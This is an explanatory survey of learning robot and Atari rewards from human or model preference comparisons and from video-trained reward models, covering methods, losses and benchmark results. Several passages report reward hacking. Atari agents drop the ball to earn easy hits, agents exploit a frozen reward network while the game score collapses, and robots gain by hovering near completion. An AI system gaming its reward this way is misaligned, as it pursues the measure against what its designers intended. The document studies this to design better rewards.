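Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to human judgments about which of two attempts went better. Someone watching a robot can often make this judgment, and it is usually easier than demonstrating the task. For example, few people could steer every joint of a one-legged robot through a backflip, but most could pick the better of two attempts. The method later became a standard way to train language models to give answers that people prefer.

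Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and later robot systems kept most of their design.

### From comparisons to a reward

A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person answers that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. The program discards pairs that get the last answer. A neural network predicts a reward for each step, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these predictions over the two clips. The model assumes that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

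P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 3 and 2, P₁ is about 0.73. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, and P₂ is 1 − P₁. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose clip 1, (0, 1) if they chose clip 2 and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. Each update raises the chosen clip's summed reward and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite answer, which is 0.27 if the person chose clip 1 and 0.73 if they chose clip 2. Less likely answers therefore change the network more.

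The person never scores individual steps. But if they keep preferring clips in which a gripper closes on a cube over clips in which it doesn't, the network can fit all those labels by giving a high reward at the moment the gripper closes.

Sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preference when the clips are equally long. The constant can still change which behaviour is best if episodes can end early, as it did with discriminator rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because ending an episode when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task that didn't come from the labels. They penalised falling instead, and the agent had to infer the penalty from comparisons.

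People also press the wrong key sometimes. If the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower sum, the loss for that label is about 10, and training may distort the network's other predictions to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This replaces P₁ with 0.9P₁ + 0.05 and limits the loss from any single choice to about 3.

### Labelling while the agent learns

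Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning updates it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. The reward network trains on the comparisons collected so far.

Labelling has to continue because the policy keeps reaching situations that the earlier clips didn't show. When the experimenters collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies.

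To choose pairs of clips for comparison, the program trains three reward networks on different samples of the labels and selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The basic idea predates the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues by several years. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published *Preference-based policy learning* in 2011, and Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences in 2012. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, but their experiments relied on simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues followed the approach that Akrour's group took in *APRIL* (2012) and a later paper. That work covered small discrete worlds and continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom. It assumed that the reward was a weighted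 sum of hand-coded features, which the 2017 system did not need.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid each task's true reward from the agents that learned from comparisons. Contractors who didn't know the method labelled most of the clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. Other agents learned from synthetic labels, produced by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. A third group trained directly on the true reward.

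With 700 labels, the robot agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the network also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they worked clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this helped more than the hand-written formula's bonus for staying upright.

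The contractors' instructions for comparing clips were quite specific. For the one-legged Hopper, what mattered most was moving its centre to the right, and height only broke ties. For a robot arm, spending part of the clip near the target and part far away counted as worse than staying at a medium distance, which amounts to a penalty that grows faster than distance. Much of the knowledge an engineer would have put into a reward formula went into these instructions instead. But nobody had to choose weights or measure anything, and contractors could apply the instructions to behaviour the engineer had not foreseen.

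Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from the original rewards because people can't see torques in a video. A physical robot would still need some such penalty, and comparing short clips is a poor way to learn it.

The Atari agents got 5,500 labels from people. Agents with synthetic labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. They came close on Seaquest and Q\*bert but learned more slowly, and they never matched them on Space Invaders and Breakout. Labels from people usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent with human labels never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

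On the driving game Enduro, an agent trained with human labels did better than one trained on the true reward. The agent scores by overtaking other cars, which rarely happens when it drives randomly, and people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. Their labels shaped the reward, even though no one had written a shaping term. The evidence is thin because each result with human labels comes from a single training run.

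No reward function existed for the backflip, and the researchers labelled the clips themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. A simulated cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers could judge these results only by eye.

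They also tried fitting the network to each clip's exact total reward instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, even though a total contains more information than a comparison, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, already more than the roughly $25 of computing time for an Atari run.

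### Adding demonstrations

An untrained agent's clips are often all equally bad, so people can't convey much by comparing them. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester. The agent then went through the same loop of comparisons, with up to 6,800 labels. In some runs, the program also generated labels automatically, on the assumption that a clip from the expert was better than one from the agent just after imitation training.

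Combining demonstrations with preference comparisons beat imitation alone on at least seven of nine Atari games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a long way before it scores, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress.

The next table compares the average scores of two agents that both had demonstrations. One learned its reward from synthetic comparisons and the automatic labels, and the other received the game's true reward.

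| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did worse in seven games, sometimes by a wide margin. The test was harsh, because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agent received every point it scored. Preference comparisons also do a poor job of showing how much better one option is. A choice between 10 points and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100, so the network can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the two. In Seaquest, the labels didn't capture how much more the agent could score by bringing divers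 to the surface than by shooting enemies.

Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, but some of the shortfall came from labels meant to help the agent. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Booth's participants made much the same mistake when they rewarded each state according to how good it looked.

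The worst reward hacking appeared when Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had learned behaviour that earned more predicted reward than it deserved. When annotators keep labelling during training, they soon see clips of such behaviour and mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation in runs where labelling continued.

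This limits how fully a preference model can replace a formula. An engineer can reuse a formula in the next project, perhaps with known loopholes, but a preference model may stay reliable only while somebody keeps checking how agents trained on it behave.

### Fewer labels per task

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, dealt with the uninformative early clips without using demonstrations. Before any labelling starts, their agent practises reaching varied states, with the reward

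r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the k-th nearest of the states it has stored. Unfamiliar states earn more, so the first clips show a range of behaviour. PEBBLE also keeps all the agent's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward network changes. Christiano and colleagues had used learning algorithms that discard old experience, since these cope better when the reward keeps changing.

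With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. It also did so on six tasks with a simulated arm, but these needed more labels, with budgets of up to 10,000 on four of them and up to 50,000 on the other two (opening a drawer and sweeping a block into a hole). At 750 labels an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues used in their estimates, one person would need about 67 hours to provide 50,000 labels, and an engineer could write and tune quite a few distance terms in that time.

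The researchers also gave some labels themselves. Fifty were enough to teach Hopper a backflip, compared with 900 four years earlier, although nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on only one leg, but it walked on both after 200 human comparisons.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

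A program that always picks the clip with the higher reward is a better teacher than any person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers with more human faults:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often gets close pairs wrong |
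| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

They tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. Both methods worked well with teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties. On a four-legged robot, such teachers were even more useful than the oracle, which has to choose however similar the clips are. Wrong answers were a bigger problem, and both methods often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. This is a realistic worry, because a 10% error rate is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues measured in people.

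### The formula behind the labels

All six of these teachers take their answers from a reward function that an engineer wrote. The scripted teacher in PEBBLE's benchmark runs did the same, and most of the labels in the work with demonstrations also came from such a function. When an agent matches the true reward in such an experiment, it has recovered a formula from comparisons that the same formula generated. These experiments still depend on a hand-written reward, which the experimenters use to answer the comparisons but hide from the agent.

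Lee and colleagues point out that real human input would be too slow for testing many algorithms, and that researchers can't look up a person's true reward to check the results. Synthetic labels are therefore useful for finding out which algorithm needs fewer comparisons, but they are weak evidence that anyone can do without a reward formula.

The teacher's labels also depend on which reward formula it uses. The B-Pref tasks all have dense rewards. Suppose the arm from the earlier example fails to pick up its cube in both clips, but its gripper is closer to the cube in one of them. A teacher with the full formula prefers that clip because of the distance terms. If the teacher had only the success bracket, it would label every such pair a tie until the arm first succeeded. Synthetic labels from a dense reward therefore pass the engineer's shaping terms on to the agent.

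A person's judgment could replace the distance terms in this case, because a person can see that one gripper is closer. But showing that this works requires labels from people, or from another judge without access to the formula.

### Real people and real robots

None of the four main studies above used a physical robot. It is unclear how many other studies have had people compare clips of one, but the field's standard results don't depend on such experiments. The method saves human time by letting the agent practise a great deal between labels. This tradeoff is worthwhile in a simulator, where practice takes very few resources, but less so on hardware.

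More recent studies have replaced the scripted teacher with people, though still in simulation. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted and human labels on seven sets of recorded behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. On the four arm tasks, which were labelled by four people from outside robotics, the averages differed by less than half a point. The loss was larger for a two-legged walker, whose score on one set fell from 108 to 91. Human labels seem to be good enough for simple arm tasks, although two of the four tasks have the same scripted-label score and error range, which may be a copying error.

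In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons while a simulated arm learned to open a window. PEBBLE performed poorly with so few labels. A method that kept a simple hand-written reward and learned a correction to it learned faster and reached higher success rates. The volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a rough reference, which may have influenced their judgements.

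In *OHP-RL* (2026), people supervised a real robot arm on three tasks and stepped in when it did something undesirable, rather than comparing clips. The algorithm treated these interventions as information about their preferences. One task was to press a bell safely, from above. A sparse reward still defined success, while the interventions guided how the arm achieved it, which an engineer would otherwise do with shaping terms and penalties.

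Among legged robots, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) cites a study that used people's preferences to generate gaits for bipedal walkers.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, can replace the human judge when judging requires only looking at pictures and knowing what, for example, a folded cloth looks like. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses one this way. A person writes a short description of the goal. The program then picks two images from the agent's experience and prompts the model to describe how well each one achieves the goal. A second prompt turns that answer into a preference label, and the program discards pairs for which the model reports no difference. PEBBLE then learns a reward from the remaining labels and uses it to train the agent.

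The seven simulated tasks included folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Rewards for such tasks are awkward to write by hand. A formula for cloth folding, for example, has to track many separate points on the cloth. Wang and colleagues report that their method learned to solve a range of these tasks and did substantially better than asking the model for a score between 0 and 1, or measuring how well an image matches the description, as MineCLIP does with video clips. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found that people give more consistent comparisons than scores.

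These labels don't come from a hand-written reward, so the objection to synthetic teachers doesn't apply. Training no longer uses the formula, and people only describe the goal and design the prompt.

A single image can't show how fast or jerkily a robot is moving, but Wang and colleagues assume that images are enough to judge success. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues would have needed many more comparisons to do as well with single frames as with clips. Needing more comparisons matters less when a model makes them, though each query still takes computation. The model can't see the torque penalties either, just as people couldn't.

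Many variations followed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites several from 2025 and 2026, including one in which the model ranks whole lists instead of pairs.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems: queries are expensive, and the models often return no preference when a comparison is visually difficult. The method queries only pairs that the model is likely to be able to tell apart. It trains the agent first on guidance generated by a vision-language model and later on comparisons. The paper reports an average success rate of 88.9% on manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines. The system also learned three tasks entirely through practice on Mobile ALOHA, a physical two-armed robot.

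Three tasks aren't many, but this is better evidence for real robots than the older benchmarks provide. It also fits a pattern in which comparisons are poor at getting an agent started but refine its behaviour well once there is something worth comparing. To get the agent started, Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations, PEBBLE used a reward for novelty, and SPEAR uses a model's suggestions.

Some recent systems use reward formulas again, but engineers don't have to write them. *CoRe* (2026) uses a vision-language model's comparisons to design and tune a structured reward, and trains a second network on comparisons of videos to capture what the structured part misses. It outperformed existing methods on simulated and real manipulation tasks. Its designers argue that keeping structured terms makes the rest of the reward easier to learn.

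*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the vision-language model's comparisons instead of fitting a reward model first. Like behavioural cloning, this removes the hand-written reward without replacing it with a learned one. Most researchers still fit a reward model, and larger video-based reward models such as Robometer are now also trained partly on comparisons of whole trajectories.

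## Can video-trained models supply the reward for robot manipulation?

A hand-written manipulation reward usually depends on the positions of objects, which can be read directly from a simulator but which a physical robot has to estimate. Engineers often have to install extra sensors just to measure whether a task succeeded, as Sermanet, Xu and Levine pointed out in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016).

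A reward model that works from ordinary camera images needs none of this equipment. Such models can now improve a real robot's policy without anyone scoring its attempts. But researchers have mostly compared them with each other and with outcome rewards, so it is less clear how they would do against a good hand-written reward formula.

### A formula that needs the block's exact angle

In 2018 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand, known as Dactyl, to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, give its reward at each step as

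rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

Here dₜ is the angle in radians between the block's orientation and the target before the step, and dₜ₊₁ is the angle after it. The hand also gets 5 for each target it reaches and −20 for dropping the block. The program sets a new target each time the hand reaches one.

The angle term is a shaping term. Apart from discounting, it has the potential-based form with Φ = −d, so the hand can't gain reward by rocking the block back and forth. A target is never more than half a turn (π radians) away, so the angle term adds up to at most 3.14 per target, less than the reward of 5 for reaching it.

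No term in the reward refers to the fingers, but the hand still learned techniques that people use, such as holding the block with some fingers while moving the others to a new grip.

The angle term requires the block's exact orientation at every step, which was easy to supply because all the training took place in simulation. On the physical hand, the policy still needed the block's position and orientation as inputs. These came from either a motion-capture system that tracks markers on the block or a network that estimates both from three cameras. Training on the physical hand would have required the same equipment to compute the reward.

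OpenAI kept the same three terms in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). It put the extra effort into computation, running about 13,000 years of simulated practice, and into a program that gradually widened the range of simulated conditions such as friction and gravity.

Later projects with robot hands also used hand-written reward formulas, some of them longer. In *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022), the hand sometimes got stuck with badly twisted fingers, so the experimenters added a penalty on the fourth power of each finger's sideways joint angle. Doubling the angle makes this penalty 16 times as large, so it hardly affects ordinary movements. *AnyRotate* (2024) uses ten terms, including a reward for good contacts and penalties for bad contacts, torque and mechanical work. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) uses only three: a reward for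 spinning a cube, a penalty for dropping it and a penalty for sudden changes in the commands. Its simulation includes other terms, such as a penalty for energy use, but the experimenters set their weights to zero.

Engineers have therefore had little reason to stop using these formulas in simulation. Video-trained rewards matter most when the robot practises in the real world.

### From a few videos to a reward

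Sermanet and colleagues learned a reward from a handful of videos in which a person does the task with their own hands. They ran every frame through a network that had been trained to recognise everyday objects, and used its internal activations as features. The method has three stages:

1. Split each video into steps, so that the frames within a step have features as similar as possible.
2. Train a classifier to recognise each step.
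3. Combine the classifiers' outputs into one reward that rises from step to step.

This method drastically simplifies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It treats every feature at every moment as independent and every sequence of images as possible, so it doesn't have to sum over all trajectories. This makes it possible to learn from only 11 to 19 short videos. A real robot learned to open a door from videos of a human hand doing it. The experimenters still had to choose the number of steps.

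A year later, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained the features themselves on video. Two people filmed the same action with smartphones from different angles. The network turns each image into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of two images taken at the same moment from different angles, and pushes apart those of images taken at different moments from the same angle:

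‖f(anchor) − f(same moment)‖² + margin < ‖f(anchor) − f(other moment)‖²

Neighbouring frames of someone pouring a drink look almost identical, so the network has to represent something like the amount of liquid in the cup to tell them apart. It also has to ignore the background and the lighting to match frames from the two camera angles.

The reward compares the robot's camera image with the frame at the same point in a single human demonstration. If w and v are the two embeddings, it is

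R = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(c + ‖w − v‖²)

where c is a small constant. The squared term gives strong guidance when the robot is far from the demonstration. It is almost flat close to the demonstration, where the second term still rewards small improvements. A real robot learned to pour this way. The embedding is learned, but the rest is a tracking reward whose form and weights α and β the researchers chose by hand.

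VIP (Ma et al., 2022) removed the need for videos of the particular task. It trains an embedding on a large collection of everyday human videos, with no robot data, so that the distance between an image and a picture of the goal behaves like a value function. The reward is the decrease in this distance from one frame to the next, which has the same form as Dactyl's dₜ − dₜ₊₁ but uses a learned distance instead of the angle.

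VIP still requires the user to supply a picture of the goal. Sermanet and colleagues had already pointed out that a robot may be able to complete the task in a way that looks quite different from the picture, and that the picture doesn't show which details matter. For a door, for instance, only the position matters, even though the colour also changes with the light.

### Learning to recognise success

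A simpler option is to learn only the outcome reward, using a success classifier, a network that estimates from a camera image whether the task is complete. The classifier can replace the bracket in the arm's formula, but not the distance terms.

A learner may find images that the classifier wrongly accepts, perhaps by holding the gripper where it blocks the camera's view of the cube. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) dealt with this by having a person label more images during training. The program picks some of the states the robot has reached, the person marks each as a success or a failure, and the classifier trains on those labels, so the person doesn't have to think of every kind of failure in advance. Continued labelling protected the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues in much the same way.

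HIL-SERL (Luo et al., 2024) used success classifiers to train real robot arms on precise tasks such as assembling electronics. People gave a few demonstrations and took over the arm when it went wrong. The arms reached near-perfect success on most tasks after one to two and a half hours of training. HIL-SERL didn't need a dense reward, learned or hand-written, because the demonstrations and corrections helped the arms reach their first successes.

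### Reward models for many tasks

A success classifier needs new images for every task. Researchers have since built reward models that need only a video and a written instruction, usually by adapting vision-language models. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as reward functions across many tasks and robots. By July 2026, the field was large enough for a survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*.

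Some of these systems use a general model without further training. GVL gives the model a video's frames in shuffled order, so that it can't simply count upwards, and has it estimate the progress in each. TOPReward's reward is the probability that the model answers "true" when prompted to judge whether the video completes the task. Other systems train on robot data. VLAC predicts the change in progress between two frames, and Robo-Dopamine predicts a similar change but is designed to use a picture of the goal as well. RoboReward gives a whole attempt a score from 1 to 5. ReWiND trains a small network on recordings that it partly plays backwards to imitate failure.

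Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, compared all six with their own model, Robometer. They filmed successful, mediocre and failed attempts at three institutions, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. They then checked whether each model's final scores put attempts at the same task in the right order, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

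Random scores give about 0, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.01 |
| VLAC | 0.08 |
| TOPReward | 0.13 |
| GVL | 0.19 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer, trained on its own data | 0.64 |

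A score of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. (The paper's text reports 0.66 instead of 0.64, and 976 test videos, whereas an appendix lists 571.) With the same training data, Robometer's method adds 0.05 to the better RoboReward score, and the larger dataset adds another 0.09.

Some of the competitors were at a disadvantage, since Robo-Dopamine ran without its goal picture and RoboReward is meant to judge finished attempts. Each team's best model comes out ahead on that team's own test. On RoboReward's benchmark, which measures the average error of scores from 1 to 5, the error is 0.67 for the larger RoboReward model, 0.69 for the general model GPT-5 mini, and 0.75 for a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data. GPT-5 mini did badly in the table above, where it is the model behind GVL. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference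 to the coarse scores and to RoboReward's benchmark judging only the final frame.

They also tested the kind of comparison that RL-VLM-F uses, in which a vision-language model judges two images. GPT-5 mini, given only the final frame of each attempt, picked the better attempt 55.5% of the time, barely above chance. Robometer, which compares whole videos, was right 82.5% of the time.

### How Robometer learns progress

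Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. It takes a written instruction and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames during training. For every frame of the first video, it estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete, using only that frame and earlier ones. If there are two videos, it also predicts which attempt is better.

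Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

In a successful recording with T frames, the progress label for frame t is t/T, so the label halfway through is 0.5. The network assigns a probability to each of ten bins between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average of the bins, weighted by those probabilities.

The success label is 1 for frames once the task is complete and 0 for frames well before that. Training ignores frames just before completion because it is often hard to tell from the image whether the task is done.

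The preference loss trains the network to pick the better of two videos. Christiano and colleagues scored each clip separately and compared the totals. Robometer processes both videos together, so it can compare their details directly. When Liang and colleagues scored the videos separately, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

Nobody has to watch the pairs and choose. The program builds them in three ways:

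- It pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, using the success labels or scores that came with the data.
- It pairs recordings of two different tasks and gives the instruction for one of them. The other recording gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- It pairs part of a successful recording with a rewound version of it.

Suppose an eight-frame recording shows the arm carrying the cube to the bin. A rewound version might play frames 2 to 7 and then run back to frame 4, so the progress label rises to 7/8 and falls to 4/8. Real failures rarely look like this, since a cube that slips out of the gripper doesn't retrace its path. But rewinding was the most useful of the three methods. Without it, the ranking score fell to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without the different-task pairs and 0.59 without the pairs of better and worse attempts.

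Robometer's training set has 1,059,370 pairs of video and description, from 21 kinds of robot. An attempt filmed from two angles can appear twice. About 80% of the pairs are expert demonstrations, nearly all by robots, and 13% come from collections that mix successes and failures. Videos showing only people make up 3.5%, so Robometer learns mostly from robot video and much less from human video than VIP did.

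### Progress as a matter of time

The label t/T needs no annotator, but it is accurate only if the task advances at a steady rate. If the person controlling the robot hesitates for five seconds, the label keeps rising. Closing the gripper on the cube takes a fraction of a second, so it barely changes the label, even though the rest of the task depends on that grasp. Time is an even poorer guide to progress when a robot makes a mistake and recovers, a case that the benchmark *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) covers.

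People also had to decide when a task was finished. Operators often keep recording while the arm returns to its resting position, so the last frame often comes after the task is done. For each source, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings, marked the moment of completion and set one cut-off for the whole source, which took about two minutes. Where recordings ended too irregularly, they used them only in comparisons, as they did with all the videos of people in kitchens.

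Robometer's progress estimate also depends on how detailed the written instruction is. The estimate stalled or fell partway through the task when the instruction was just "Make coffee", but kept rising when the instruction listed the steps. The list provided some of the information about intermediate steps that an engineer's milestones provide in Minecraft.

One common test of progress models measures how closely their estimates follow time in a successful video. A clock would get a perfect score without any information about the task. The ablations, in which Liang and colleagues removed parts of the training, show how little this test reveals. Robometer trained on progress labels alone follows time almost as well as the full version (0.93 against 0.94), but it is much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones:

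| Training | Ranking, simulated tasks | Gap, simulated tasks | Ranking, new real scenes | Gap, new real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With failed attempts also added | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| All of these, but a network without vision-language pretraining | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

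The gap is the average difference between the final progress estimates of successful and failed attempts. Even the full model's gap is only 0.32 on real scenes, so a failed attempt can still earn a good deal of reward. The network in the last row is also much smaller, with 500 million parameters, so we can't attribute its failure to the missing pretraining alone.

### Practice on a real arm

The main robot experiment started with π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence trained to imitate recorded actions. The task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. π0 succeeded in 20% of attempts.

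Liang and colleagues improved π0's performance with a method called DSRL, which leaves the model itself unchanged. π0 turns random noise into arm movements, and DSRL learns which noise leads to movements that earn more reward. Robometer supplied the progress reward and determined when the task was complete, which ended the attempt. People only had to put the objects back.

After 10,000 steps, which took at most 45 minutes, the arm succeeded in 85% of attempts. With RoboReward and the same procedure, it succeeded in 55%. In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put on the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

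Each figure comes from 20 test attempts, so 85% and 55% are 17 and 11 successes. If the two rewards were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 12. The improvement over π0, from 4 successes to 17, is much too large to be luck.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the dense reward, because the experiment had no run in which a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. DSRL might have done just as well with such labels, since π0 already succeeded one time in five. HIL-SERL's results show that real arms can learn quickly from a success-or-failure reward alone when they have help getting started.

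Liang and colleagues compared Robometer's reward with an outcome reward in two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave door. A policy trained from scratch learned two to four times faster with Robometer's reward. They chose these tasks because the outcome reward eventually leads to almost 100% success, so the learned reward reduced the practice needed but didn't make a new skill possible.

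They also trained policies on fixed recordings of successes and failures, with a robot arm that doesn't appear in Robometer's training data. With Robometer's reward, success rates on two tasks averaged 2.4 times those with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and an outcome reward. They tried each reward at three discount factors, and Robometer worked best at γ = 0.9, where a distant outcome reward counts for almost nothing.

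None of these experiments included a hand-written dense reward for comparison. The drawer and the microwave would have been ideal for one, because the simulator tracks how far each is open and the formula would fit on one line. Robometer might well have performed worse than the formula, but that would not make it less useful in a real kitchen, where no one has measured how far the drawer is open. Until someone runs the comparison, we don't know how much performance a team gives up by replacing a good formula with a video model.

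### The penalty that stayed

According to an appendix, Liang and colleagues added a hand-written term to Robometer's progress estimate in the reward for the bowl task. The term was −1 at every step until success and 0 on success.

This term corrects a flaw that the progress estimate shares with some of the rewards that Booth and colleagues' participants wrote: lingering in a fairly good state can pay better than doing the task. Suppose one robot finishes in 100 steps, with its estimated progress rising evenly from 0 to 1. Another gets to 0.9 after 90 steps and hovers there until the time limit of 240 steps. Without discounting, their returns are:

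| Reward | Finishes the task | Hovers near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimate alone | 50.5 | 176 |
| Progress estimate plus the hand-written term | −48.5 | −64 |

When the reward is progress alone, hovering yields more than three times as much reward as finishing. The added term changes the reward before success to p − 1, where p is the estimated progress. Each step before success then carries a penalty equal to the estimated fraction of the task that remains, so the robot can't gain by waiting.

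The two-stage task needed another adjustment. The hand-written term was −2 per step in the first stage and −1 in the second, so any step in the second stage received at least as much reward as any step in the first, however badly the model estimated progress.

In this system the learned model replaced the distance terms and the success test, and a person wrote a short formula that made the model's output safe to maximise. The designers could also have rewarded the change in progress from one step to the next, as VIP does, so that the robot gained no reward by hovering.

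The reward contains no penalty on torque or jerky motion. Like people comparing clips, Robometer can't see forces, and the Robometer paper notes that it may miss a loose grip until the object visibly slips. The lack of a penalty probably mattered less in this experiment because π0 still generated all the movements, which it had learned from recordings of people controlling the arm.

### Full marks for the wrong object

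RoboReward performed poorly because it often gave the highest score, 5 out of 5, when the robot picked up something other than the bowl. The system treated this score as success, so it ended the attempt and rewarded the robot for the mistake. During training on the bowl task, 45 of the 51 successes RoboReward reported were false, while all 18 that Robometer reported were real.

In the two-stage task, π0 tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often classified this as success, so the robot moved on to the lid. After training, the robot dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

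The set-up was unusually demanding, though, because the reward model's output could end the attempt at any step. If a model wrongly labelled 1% of images as successes and its errors were independent, a failed attempt of 240 steps would have a 91% chance of triggering at least one false success. The real figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together. A model that judges only finished attempts, the intended use in *RoboReward*, has one chance per attempt to make this mistake.

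Robometer also makes mistakes. On 100 recordings of a real arm in unfamiliar scenes, it detected 77% of failures but classified 30% of successful attempts as failures, averaged over seven tasks. On towel folding, it correctly classified only slightly more than half of the failures and slightly more than half of the successes. Its ranking score on RoboFAC, a separate collection of robot failures, was 0.44, and it reached 0.80 only after further training on recordings from that collection. A team with an unusual task may therefore still have to collect and label its own failures.

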